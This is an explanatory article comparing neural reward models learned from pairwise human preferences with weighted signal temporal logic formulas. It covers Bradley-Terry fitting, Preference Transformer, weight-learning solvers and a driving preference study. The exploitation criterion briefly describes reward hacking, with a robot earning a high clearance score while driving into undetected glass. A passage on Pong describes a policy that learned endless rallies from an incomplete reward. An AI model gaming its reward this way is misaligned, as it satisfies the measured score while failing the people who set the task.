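# Temporal logic versus neural reward models learned from human preferences

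## What are the two ways to turn comparisons into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a number called the reward. The rules of a board game supply that number, but most of what people want from a robot or a car has no such rules, so researchers have developed ways to learn the reward from people's judgements. A common method uses comparisons. A person says which of two trajectories (recorded sequences of a system's states, and sometimes its actions, over time) is better, and a program then fits a scoring function that agrees with the answers as far as possible. The scoring function is usually a neural network. A smaller line of research, mostly in robotics and automated driving, instead uses a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, and learns the formula's weights or structure.

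### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued for learning from comparisons, using the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple hand-written function often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this works poorly for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person could also score the robot's behaviour throughout training, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people judge only a small sample of the behaviour and the fitted function scores the rest.

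In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The work took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward function.

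People also find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either, which is the starting point of *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023). *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier user research in which people answered comparisons more accurately than yes-or-no questions about whether a behaviour was acceptable, but each comparison gave less information. A comparison ranks two trajectories without showing whether either is good.

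### From answers to scores

To get from answers to a reward, one needs an assumption about how scores produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of choosing one item over another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score R gives, for trajectories A and B:

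P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

For a trajectory of n steps, the score is a sum of per-step rewards, where s is the state and a the action at each step:

R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first formula by exp(R(A)) turns it into a logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B). If the scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

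Since only the difference counts, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and you can't tell from a score of −3 or +40 whether a trajectory is acceptable. The model also places every trajectory on a single scale, so it can't represent a person who finds two outcomes incomparable. Rahmani and Fu (2025) raise this objection in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. The model also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. Real people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance that an answer is random. Despite these simplifications, the formula is still in regular use. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026), two recent methods for reinforcement learning from comparisons, both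 fit summed per-step rewards this way.

### A neural network as the score

A neural reward model is a network that takes the state and action at one moment and outputs a single number, the per-step reward r. In the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used, the input is the last four observations. The program adds up the network's outputs along each trajectory of a pair and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, which returns a predicted probability for the person's answer.

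For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A 2 points higher than B, the loss is about 0.13 when the person chose A and about 2.13 when the person chose B. A tie counts as half a choice for each side. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred trajectories and lowers those of rejected ones. Reward models for language models are trained with the same loss, but as Lambert describes, the network usually takes a whole prompt and response and returns one score instead of a sum over steps.

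No one labels which moment made a trajectory better. The network is trained to produce per-step rewards whose sums fit people's choices, and usually many different sets of rewards would fit. If people keep choosing clips in which a robot stays upright, the learned reward may depend on posture or on something else that coincided with it in those clips. Because the rewards are summed, a bad moment lowers the total by a finite amount, and enough good moments can make up for it.

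### A formula as the score

Signal temporal logic (STL) comes from a different tradition, in which engineers check recorded signals against a written specification. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL. A later article by Maler and Ničković gives a typical property from circuit design, in which a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

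Formulas are built from predicates, which are tests on the state at one moment, such as "speed is below the limit". Three operators extend them over time. "Always" requires a condition at every moment of an interval, as in "always keep one metre away". "Eventually" requires it at some moment in the interval, as in "eventually reach the goal". "Until" links two conditions, as in "stay stopped until the crossing is clear". These operators can be nested and combined with "and", "or" and "not". *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) gives the example "always, between times 0 and 7, eventually within 3 units, the signal is positive", which allows the signal to dip below zero as long as it soon recovers.

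A formula alone only sorts trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Ranking them requires a number, and the standard choice is robustness, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. It goes back to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). The calculation starts with the predicates and works up to the whole formula.

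| Part of the formula | Holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate ("speed is below the limit") | the test holds at that moment | the margin: limit minus speed |
| not A | A fails | minus the value of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always A | A holds at every moment of the interval | the smallest value of A over the interval |
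| eventually A | A holds at some moment of the interval | the largest value of A over the interval |
| A until B | B holds at some moment, and A holds up to then | for each possible moment, the smaller of B's value then and A's smallest value so far; then the largest of these |

"Always" therefore means "and" applied across all times in the interval, and "eventually" means "or" applied across them. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the example "always x > 3", whose robustness is the smallest value of x − 3 over the interval. If x takes the values 5, 4 and 6, the margins are 2, 1 and 3, so the robustness is 1.

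A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates it; a result of exactly zero is inconclusive. The Bradley-Terry score has no such fixed zero. Because the score is built from minima and maxima rather than a sum, a single predicate at a single moment determines its value. Mehdipour and colleagues list this as a weakness of standard robustness, because improvements anywhere else leave the score unchanged. For a safety rule it can be desirable, because twenty seconds of careful driving then do not offset a collision.

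Taking the minimum is also a problem when a formula joins conditions measured in different units, such as metres of clearance and metres per second of speed. Somebody has to decide how much clearance counts as much as a given amount of speed, and people's comparisons can be used to set that ratio.

### Weights, and what they cannot change

Weighted STL (WSTL), which Mehdipour and colleagues introduced, attaches positive weights to subformulas and times. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version in which each weight multiplies its corresponding value, so the score of "A and B" becomes min(w₁ × value of A, w₂ × value of B). When every weight is one, the score equals ordinary robustness.

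The formula "eventually reach the goal and always keep clear" gives each trajectory two margins. The goal margin is how far inside the goal area the trajectory is at its best moment, and the clearance margin is how far it is from obstacles at its tightest moment. Trajectory P only just reaches the goal but stays far from obstacles. Q gets well inside the goal area but passes closer to an obstacle on the way. R cuts through the forbidden zone.

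| Trajectory | Goal margin | Clearance margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| R | any positive value | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Without weights, P wins by 0.5 to 0.4. Multiplying clearance by 3 raises Q's clearance term from 0.4 to 1.2, which is still below its goal margin of 1.5, so Q's score becomes 1.2. P's score stays at 0.5 because its goal margin was already the smaller term, so Q now wins. With the goal weight held at 1, Q wins whenever the clearance weight is above 1.25. A person who prefers Q to P has therefore shown that the ratio of the clearance weight to the goal weight is above 1.25.

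The Bradley-Terry model can use scores that don't come from a network, so these could go into the same logistic curve. With equal weights, it would predict that people choose P about 52% of the time, and with weights of 1 and 3, that they choose Q about 67% of the time.

R's score, however, is negative under all positive weights, because its clearance term is −0.1 times a positive number and the minimum can be no larger than that term. A tiny weight can bring the score close to zero, but it stays negative. Karagulle and colleagues give a short proof that positive weights never change a score's sign, because multiplying by a positive number keeps a value's sign, and the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its inputs.

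So no set of comparisons, however lopsided, can produce weights that rank a violating trajectory above a satisfying one. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, present this as a safety guarantee, which it is to the extent that the formula captures what safety means. But the guarantee can conflict with what people prefer. In the 2024 driving paper, drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. If the formula requires a full stop, no weights will reproduce that preference, whereas a neural reward model fitted to the same answers could. Whether this is a strength or a weakness of the formula depends on whether its writer or the driver is right.

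Weights on moments work in the same way. Karagulle and colleagues give an example with a formula that requires two conditions to eventually hold together, and a trajectory of four moments. Without weights, the last moment scores highest, at 2. They then give the third moment a weight of 3, the last moment 1.2 and the second condition 2. The third moment now determines the score, which rises to 6. Weights can thus express that earlier is better, or that one phase of a manoeuvre matters more than another.

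Reading such weights as a list of priorities can be misleading. In the P and Q example, raising the clearance weight helped the trajectory with less clearance, because a larger multiplier makes a satisfied condition less likely to be the smallest term. The original weighted version by Mehdipour and colleagues has the opposite effect. It first scales the weights to add up to one, then multiplies each satisfied condition in an "and" by one minus its weight, so a heavier condition is more likely to decide the score. With the same weights of 1 and 3, P scores 0.375 and Q scores 0.1, so P wins. Both versions keep the sign of the score, but a clearance weight of 3 has nearly opposite meanings in the two.

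### Learning the weights or learning the formula

In everything above, somebody wrote the formula beforehand. Such a formula, with its structure fixed and its weights left open, is a template. The method in the 2025 paper by Karagulle and colleagues needs a task description in STL before it can use any feedback, whether comparisons, full rankings or demonstrations. The template defines a family of scoring functions, one for each setting of the weights, and learning means choosing one of them. The family is small compared with that of a neural network. Over 50 time steps, "eventually reach the goal and always keep clear" has 102 weights, 50 for each of the two temporal operators and two for the "and". *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, for some templates, no choice of weights can produce certain rankings of a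 given set of trajectories.

The more ambitious course is to learn the structure as well. The program then searches a grammar, the set of all formulas it may choose from. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, show such a search for a simpler temporal logic, in which each moment is a set of events that either happen or do not. Their program builds formulas from small to large, up to a size limit, and keeps those that agree with the answers so far, in some runs out of as many as 5.1 million candidates. It then picks two of the remaining formulas, constructs a sequence of events on which they disagree, and asks a teacher to accept or reject it. Each answer eliminates every formula that disagrees with it. In one run, the target rule required a delivery robot to follow each pickup with a delivery before making another pickup. The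 program found the rule after a simulated teacher labeled 16 sequences and gave one hint in words. The teacher accepted or rejected single sequences instead of comparing them, so the count is weak evidence of how many comparisons a similar search would take.

Comparisons alone are an awkward basis for learning a rule about what is acceptable. Shah and colleagues assume that nobody prefers a trajectory that breaks the rule to one that keeps it. Even with that assumption, every possible set of comparisons is consistent with both a rule that allows everything and a rule that forbids everything. Their method therefore also asks for some yes-or-no labels. A template avoids the problem because its author has already set zero as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

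Others learn an automaton, a diagram of states in which each event moves the system from one state to the next. Because the current state depends on what has happened so far, an automaton can reward doing things in the right order, much as a temporal formula can. Rahmani and Fu rank the states and compare two trajectories by the ranks of the states in which they end. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden whose owner most prefers that it do the tulips first and another kind of flower after them. The owner has no view on whether tulips alone are better or worse than two kinds of flower in another order. The automaton can record that the owner has no view, which a single numerical score cannot do. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly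 as the problem grows. Their own algorithm recovers the smallest correct automaton when the comparisons cover enough of the right pairs. Hsiung and colleagues need only a polynomial number of questions, but in the exact version of their method the teacher must sometimes check a complete automaton and point out a sequence it gets wrong, along with the correct value, which few people could do for a task they can judge only by watching.

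The template with learned weights is therefore the closest alternative to a neural reward model, since both can take plain comparisons and return a score for any trajectory. They differ in what people must supply besides the comparisons, and this affects all four criteria for judging them.

- **Comparisons needed.** A template leaves less to learn, but the hours an expert spent on writing the formula do not show up in the count of answers.
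- **Readability.** What matters is whether a person who looks at the learned reward can tell which of two trajectories it will score higher, and the reversed meaning of the weights shows that a short formula is no guarantee of that.
- **Unfamiliar trajectories.** A reward fitted to one set of trajectories will sooner or later have to score others that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those on which it was trained.
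- **Exploitation.** Once a program searches for behaviour with a high score, it may find behaviour that earns the score and fails to do what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A formula is open to this through its predicates: if "clear" means the distance to the nearest obstacle that a sensor detects, and the sensor misses glass, a robot can drive into a window with an excellent clearance margin.

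## How is each reward fitted to the comparisons?

### The neural training loop

A set of comparisons collected in advance is rarely enough to train a neural reward model, because the trajectories that people need to judge change as the behaviour improves. Early in training a simulated robot mostly falls over, and comparing one fall with another gives little information about how it should run. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected comparisons throughout training, with three processes running at the same time:

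1. The policy, a second neural network that chooses the actions, acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from these trajectories and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. The program fits the reward network to all the answers so far by minimising the loss described above, which is called the cross-entropy. The policy then trains on the updated rewards.

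The first clips come from an untrained policy. In the Atari games, the program trained the reward network for a while before the policy started learning, because a policy that follows an untrained reward network may settle permanently into bad behaviour. After that, people answer questions less often as training goes on, and the rate roughly halves when the number of training steps doubles.

The reward keeps changing as the policy trains, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that work fairly well with a changing reward. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

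A network trained on only hundreds or a few thousand answers can easily memorise them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the answers, and averaged their rescaled outputs. For each network they held back about 37% of the data as a check, and tuned a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the three networks' predictions differed most. This rule was crude, and in some tasks random pairs worked better.

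Collecting new comparisons during training mattered a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part in odd ways. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

The network in this loop takes only the current observation or the last few as input, and the score is a plain sum. This is not enough for some tasks. A robot halfway through its second backflip may be in the same state as it was halfway through its first, so a reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish a double backflip from a single one.

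Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with a weighted one. For a clip of n steps:

R(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The reward rₜ now depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, including the steps after t. The scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before, and the program minimises the same cross-entropy.

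A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes both the rewards and the weights. It processes a sequence by computing how relevant each element is to every other element. Its first layers summarise, at each step, what has happened in the clip so far. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and compares the summaries across the whole clip to compute the weights, which add up to one. If all the weights are equal and the rewards don't depend on earlier steps, the model reduces to the standard one, apart from a constant factor. Nearly all the weight can also fall on one step, which then determines the score much as the moment with the smallest margin determines the robustness of "always". In one clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal, and in another clip they peaked when it flipped over.

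During training, however, the policy receives the rewards rₜ without the weights, so it maximises a different sum from the weighted one that the program fitted to people's answers.

Kim and colleagues used the same human answers to compare the standard network, the Preference Transformer, and a recurrent network that also remembers the past but weights its rewards equally when adding them up. They answered between 100 and 1,000 questions per task themselves, about pairs drawn at random from existing recordings. A policy then learned from those recordings. The table gives average results on the benchmarks' own measures and includes, for reference, a policy trained on the benchmark's true reward.

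| Tasks | Standard network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Walking and hopping | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The weights, the transformer or both must have contributed to the gain in the mazes, since the recurrent network had memory too. The two simpler models also did worse with human answers than with artificial ones computed from the benchmark's per-step reward, which suggests that people don't judge a clip by adding up its moments with equal weight. With 300 answers, a simulated robot learned to do double backflips using the Preference Transformer, but not using the standard network.

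Reward models for language models score a whole response using their output at its last token (a word or piece of a word). Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the outputs at earlier tokens. Seven standard models picked the better of two full responses 84% to 94% of the time, but only 48% to 60% of the time from their outputs halfway through, which is close to guessing. Adding loss terms that push the intermediate outputs towards the final score raised the halfway figure for the largest model from 60% to 89%. Lambert notes that developers usually train on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

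The person who writes a temporal formula specifies how it depends on the past before any comparisons are collected. For example, "eventually reach the goal" is evaluated over the whole trajectory. The comparisons are needed only to fit the weights.

### The learning problem for a weighted formula

When Mehdipour and colleagues introduced WSTL, they expected users to set the weights. In their 2024 driving paper, Karagulle and colleagues object that end users find the weights hard to interpret, and propose to learn them from comparisons. They start with a template and a list of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected trajectory. They then look for positive weights that give the preferred trajectory the higher weighted robustness in every pair.

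Often no weights order every pair correctly. A person may contradict an earlier answer or prefer a trajectory that breaks the rule, and the template can't represent some consistent rankings. Karagulle and colleagues therefore use optimisation to look for the weights that order as many pairs correctly as possible.

The weights can be any positive numbers, but the search needs to cover only values up to 1, because minima and maxima scale with their inputs. For example, the formula "eventually reach the goal and always keep clear", with weights of 1 for the goal and 3 for clearance, gave P a score of 0.5 and Q a score of 1.2. Dividing both weights by 3 gives 1/3 and 1, and the scores fall to 0.17 and 0.4. Q still scores higher, and the order of any other pair would also stay the same.

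Formulas with several layers need one more step. Karagulle and colleagues show it on the earlier example of two conditions that must eventually hold together, with inner weights of 1 and 2 on the conditions and outer weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2 on the four moments. They first divide the inner weights by the largest, 2, to get 0.5 and 1, and multiply the outer weights by 2 to get 3, 0.6, 6 and 2.4. Together, these two changes leave every score the same. They then divide the outer weights by the largest, 6, to get 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. This shrinks every score by the same factor and keeps their order. Repeating the step from the innermost layer outwards brings the weights of any formula down to 1 or less.

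The search is hard even within these bounds, because the number of correctly ordered pairs changes only in jumps. With the goal weight at 1, the answer "Q is better than P" counts as wrong for every clearance weight below 1.25 and as right for every weight above it. Moving the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 changes nothing, so the slope there is zero and can't be used to choose which way to move the weight. The objective is not differentiable at 1.25, where it jumps.

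It is also non-convex, so good solutions can lie on both sides of a bad one. Suppose a second answer, about another pair, holds only if the clearance weight is below 1. Weights of 0.9 and 1.3 then each satisfy one answer, but 1.1 satisfies neither. Dozens of comparisons and a hundred weights can produce many such dips.

### Random sampling

The simplest solver is random search, which uses no gradients. It draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, computes the robustness of every trajectory, and counts the correctly ordered pairs. After a fixed number of draws, it keeps the setting with the highest count. In the driving paper, Karagulle and colleagues drew 1,000 settings for each training set of 35 comparisons. They also looked for settings in which the two scores of a pair differed by more than 5% of the range of all scores, so that a controller built on the formula would clearly reflect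 the preference.

Random sampling works when many different settings order the pairs well, but it can't show whether a better setting exists. In the same paper, it performed about as well as the gradient method and took far less time.

### Gradient descent with soft minima

Fitting with gradients, as is done for neural networks, requires smoothing out the jumps in the loss. These jumps have two sources. One is the count of wrongly ranked pairs, which Karagulle and colleagues replace with a steep logistic curve, so that each pair's loss falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the preferred trajectory's score rises above the other's.

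The other source is the minimum and maximum. If Q's goal term is 1.5 and its clearance term is 0.4, the minimum is 0.4, and a small change in the goal weight has no effect on it. A formula with many nested minima and maxima leaves most weights in this position, a difficulty that *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) points out. The usual remedy is a soft minimum, which lets every term have some influence. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, give the two common versions, where a larger k means a closer approximation:

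Logarithmic form: −(1/k) × log(exp(−ka₁) + exp(−ka₂) + …)

Averaging form: (a₁exp(−ka₁) + a₂exp(−ka₂) + …) / (exp(−ka₁) + exp(−ka₂) + …)

The soft maximum is the negative of the soft minimum of the negated terms. The next table shows both forms for Q and for R, the trajectory that cuts through the forbidden zone. The weights are equal, and Q and R each have a goal term of 1.5.

| Trajectory | Clearance term | True minimum | Logarithmic, k = 1 | Averaging, k = 1 | Either form, k = 10 |
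|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| R | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.28 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

When k is 1, the averaging form gives R a positive score, although R violates the formula. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns of this error. The proof that weights never change the sign of a score holds only for true minima and maxima, so a soft approximation can lose the safety guarantee that is the main argument for using a formula.

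One can choose the approximations so that their errors only lower the score. The logarithmic soft minimum is always below the true minimum, and the averaging soft maximum is never above the true maximum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) combines these two, so a trajectory with a positive score still satisfies the formula, though some satisfying trajectories get negative scores. The logarithmic soft minimum of m terms is off by at most log(m)/k. For "always" over 50 moments and k = 10, the error can reach 0.39, about as large as Q's whole margin.

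Raising k reduces the error but brings back the zero slopes. A common compromise is to start with a small k and raise it during training. Karagulle and colleagues instead set k to 10 billion, which makes the soft minimum practically a hard one. They ran the method from eleven starting points to avoid getting stuck. In the stop-sign scenario, it did about as well as random sampling but was much slower. It was too slow to converge on the more complex formula in the pedestrian scenario, so they left the method out there.

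Part of the slowness comes from software that works through a trajectory one moment at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compute the robustness at all moments in parallel, which makes the scores and their gradients considerably faster to compute on graphics processors. Their software can also compute gradients for the time limits in a formula. A program could therefore learn the 10 in "reach the goal within 10 seconds" as well as the weights, although neither improvement removes the local optima.

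### Turning products into sums

Karagulle and colleagues (2025) instead rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Each constraint in such a program limits a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, and some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 0 or 1. Standard solvers can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists.

Weighted formulas don't fit this form at first, because weights from different layers multiply each other. Written out for all moments t, the score in the P, Q and R example is the smaller of two terms:

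goal term = w₁ × largest value of (uₜ × goal margin at t)

clearance term = w₂ × smallest value of (vₜ × clearance at t)

So the clearance at moment t is multiplied by w₂ × vₜ, a product of two unknowns, which a linear program doesn't allow. Treating each product as one unknown doesn't help, as Karagulle and colleagues show in their 2026 paper on rankings. For the formula "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" over two moments, a solver that treats the four products as separate unknowns might return products of 10 for x and 10 for y at the first moment, then 10 and 12.5 at the second. The first pair requires x and y to have equal weights and the second requires them to differ, so no set of weights produces this solution.

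The 2025 paper solves the problem with logarithms, which turn products into sums:

log(w₂ × vₜ × clearance) = log w₂ + log vₜ + log(clearance)

The clearance comes from the recorded trajectory, so its logarithm is a known number. The solver finds log w₂ and log vₜ, which are then exponentiated to recover the weights. Logarithms preserve the order of positive numbers, so the same terms remain the smallest and largest, and the same trajectory scores higher in each comparison.

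To apply this to P and Q, write G for log w₁ and C for log w₂, and leave the weights on moments at 1. The logarithm of each trajectory's score is the smaller of the two entries in its row:

| Trajectory | Goal entry | Clearance entry |
|---|---|---|
| P (margins 0.5 and 2) | G − 0.693 | C + 0.693 |
| Q (margins 1.5 and 0.4) | G + 0.405 | C − 0.916 |

With G at 0, Q wins when C − 0.916 is greater than −0.693, so C must be above 0.223, the logarithm of the 1.25 threshold found earlier. If Q's tightest moment also has a weight v, its clearance entry becomes C + log v − 0.916. A clearance weight of 1.5 and a moment weight of 2 then add about 1.10 to the entry, which is the logarithm of their product, 3.

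The program represents the remaining operations, the minima and maxima, with binary variables that mark which term is smallest or largest. Other binary variables record whether each pair is in the right order, and the solver maximises the number of correctly ordered pairs.

R doesn't fit into the table, because its clearance is −0.1 and negative numbers have no logarithm. Even good trajectories have this problem, since the goal margin is negative whenever the robot is outside the goal area, which is most of its journey. Karagulle and colleagues deal with this by structural pruning. They first compute the sign of a trajectory's overall robustness, which no weights can change. Then they go through the formula from the top and delete every part whose value has a different sign, because such a part can never determine the result.

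If a 50-step trajectory satisfies the formula and is inside the goal area for its last five steps, its score is positive, so pruning deletes the 45 negative goal margins, which could not have been the maximum under any weights. Pruning keeps all 50 obstacle clearances because they are positive. R has a negative overall score, so pruning deletes the whole goal branch and every moment at which R was clear of the obstacle, leaving only the moments inside the forbidden zone. The program then takes logarithms of the absolute values and swaps minima with maxima, because the most negative number has the largest absolute value.

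Karagulle and colleagues prove that the two steps together leave the best weights unchanged, but the solver may run out of time before it finds them. For data from Formula 1 races, they started the solver from the best of 10,000 random settings and stopped it after four hours. The result ordered up to 7% more of the training pairs correctly than the starting setting did, but it was not guaranteed to be optimal.

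### Counting pairs and predicting probabilities

The two kinds of reward therefore differ in how fit is measured as well as in the scoring function. The WSTL objective counts only how many pairs are in the right order, while Bradley-Terry training also depends on the size of the score difference. With a clearance weight of 1.3, Q scores 0.52 and P scores 0.50. With a weight of 3, the scores are 1.2 and 0.5. Both weights rank Q above P, so the WSTL count is the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a person chooses Q is 50.5% with the first weight and 67% with the second, so an answer in favour of Q supports the second weight more strongly.

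This is also why the WSTL weights can stay below 1 without any loss. Dividing all scores by 3 preserves their order but lowers that 67% to 56%. The overall scale of the scores determines the model's confidence, but the WSTL objective doesn't use that scale. A learned formula can therefore predict which trajectory a person will choose, but not how often they will choose it unless someone fits the scale separately.

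The two objectives can select different rewards from the same comparisons. Suppose one candidate reward gets two of three pairs right by 0.1 points each and the third wrong by 3 points, while another gets the first two wrong by 0.1 points each and the third right by 3. The first candidate scores better under the WSTL objective because it gets two pairs right instead of one. The second scores better under cross-entropy, with a total loss of 1.5 against 4.3, because the cross-entropy penalty for a wrong pair keeps growing with the gap.

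If the person pressed the wrong button on the third answer, the count is the better guide, because a wrong answer can change it by only one pair. Cross-entropy is better if that answer reflects a strong preference. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which limits the loss from any single answer. The smoothed WSTL loss is also limited, since each pair can add at most 1.

Ties are easier to handle with the neural model, where a tie counts equally for both sides and pairs that people decline to compare are left out. The WSTL problem, as Karagulle and colleagues state it, does not allow ties because each pair must have a winner.

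A formula can also create unintended ties. The stop-sign rule requires a speed of exactly zero, so a car that stops properly satisfies it with a margin of zero. Multiplying that margin by any weight still gives zero, so all law-abiding trajectories get the same score. In the driving paper, Karagulle and colleagues had to replace the speed test with an artificial signal that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity otherwise. The infinite value never determines the minimum for a car that stops, so the rest of the formula can rank the trajectories.

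The computing costs are hard to compare because the neural loop also trains a policy and the WSTL solvers don't. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25, while 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. After the WSTL weights are fitted, a separate planner has to search for a trajectory with high weighted robustness. In a small test from the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a robot that had to visit one of two areas and then a third while avoiding a forbidden square. They learned the weights from five artificial comparisons, and flipping one answer changed the planned route.

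### Who supplies the prior knowledge

Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks in which an episode normally ends when the robot falls. That ending by itself gives the program evidence that falling is bad, so they removed it to make the reward network learn the task from people's answers.

A template builds in such knowledge, so someone has to choose the predicates, make sure that sensors can measure them, set thresholds such as the size of the goal area, and decide how the conditions combine. The 2025 paper describes this reliance on temporal logic expertise as the method's main limitation and suggests that language models could translate plain descriptions into STL.

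*RESTL* (2025) uses the neural method described at the start of this section to train a language model to write STL formulas. The model writes several candidate formulas for the same input, four automatic quality measures rank them in pairs, and Bradley-Terry reward models learn from the results. No person compares the formulas in this step. Someone who can read STL would still have to check that the formula matches what the user meant, because the weights learned from comparisons cannot correct an error in the template.

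## Which predicts people's choices better on the same data?

A direct comparison would fit a temporal logic formula and a neural reward model to the same people's answers, then count how many unseen answers each predicts. The closest experiment with human answers, in the 2024 driving paper by Karagulle and colleagues, compared a formula with models simpler than a neural reward model. Other researchers have compared neural reward models with decision trees, another readable kind of reward, using mostly artificial answers.

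### The driving study

Karagulle and colleagues simulated a car in two situations. In one, the car approaches a stop sign, and the rule requires it to stop completely and never drive backwards. In the other, a pedestrian is on a crosswalk ahead, and the car must stay behind the crosswalk and below a speed limit until the pedestrian has left.

For each situation, they generated 100 trajectories that obey the rule and formed 50 pairs, leaving out pairs too similar to tell apart. Eight participants aged 25 to 35 then chose the trajectory they preferred in each pair. Since every trajectory obeyed the rule, their choices were only about driving style, such as how the car approaches the sign and where it stops.

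For each participant, the researchers randomly split the 50 answers into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They fitted the WSTL weights by random sampling and compared the result with two standard methods. Both standard methods used a short numerical summary of each trajectory, made up of its ordinary robustness and its frequency content in five bands, which reflects how slowly or abruptly the motion changes. Because robustness is calculated from the formula, these methods also had some information from it.

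One competitor was a linear Bradley-Terry model, whose score is a weighted sum of the summary's entries. The other was a support vector machine, a classifier that takes the difference between two summaries and learns a boundary between "the first is better" and "the second is better". The boundary can be curved, so the classifier can represent more complicated preferences than a weighted sum. But it gives no score to a single trajectory, and it could even rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so a planner couldn't use it directly as a reward.

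The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over participants and splits.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| WSTL, gradient method | 80.2 | 72.4 | – | – |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

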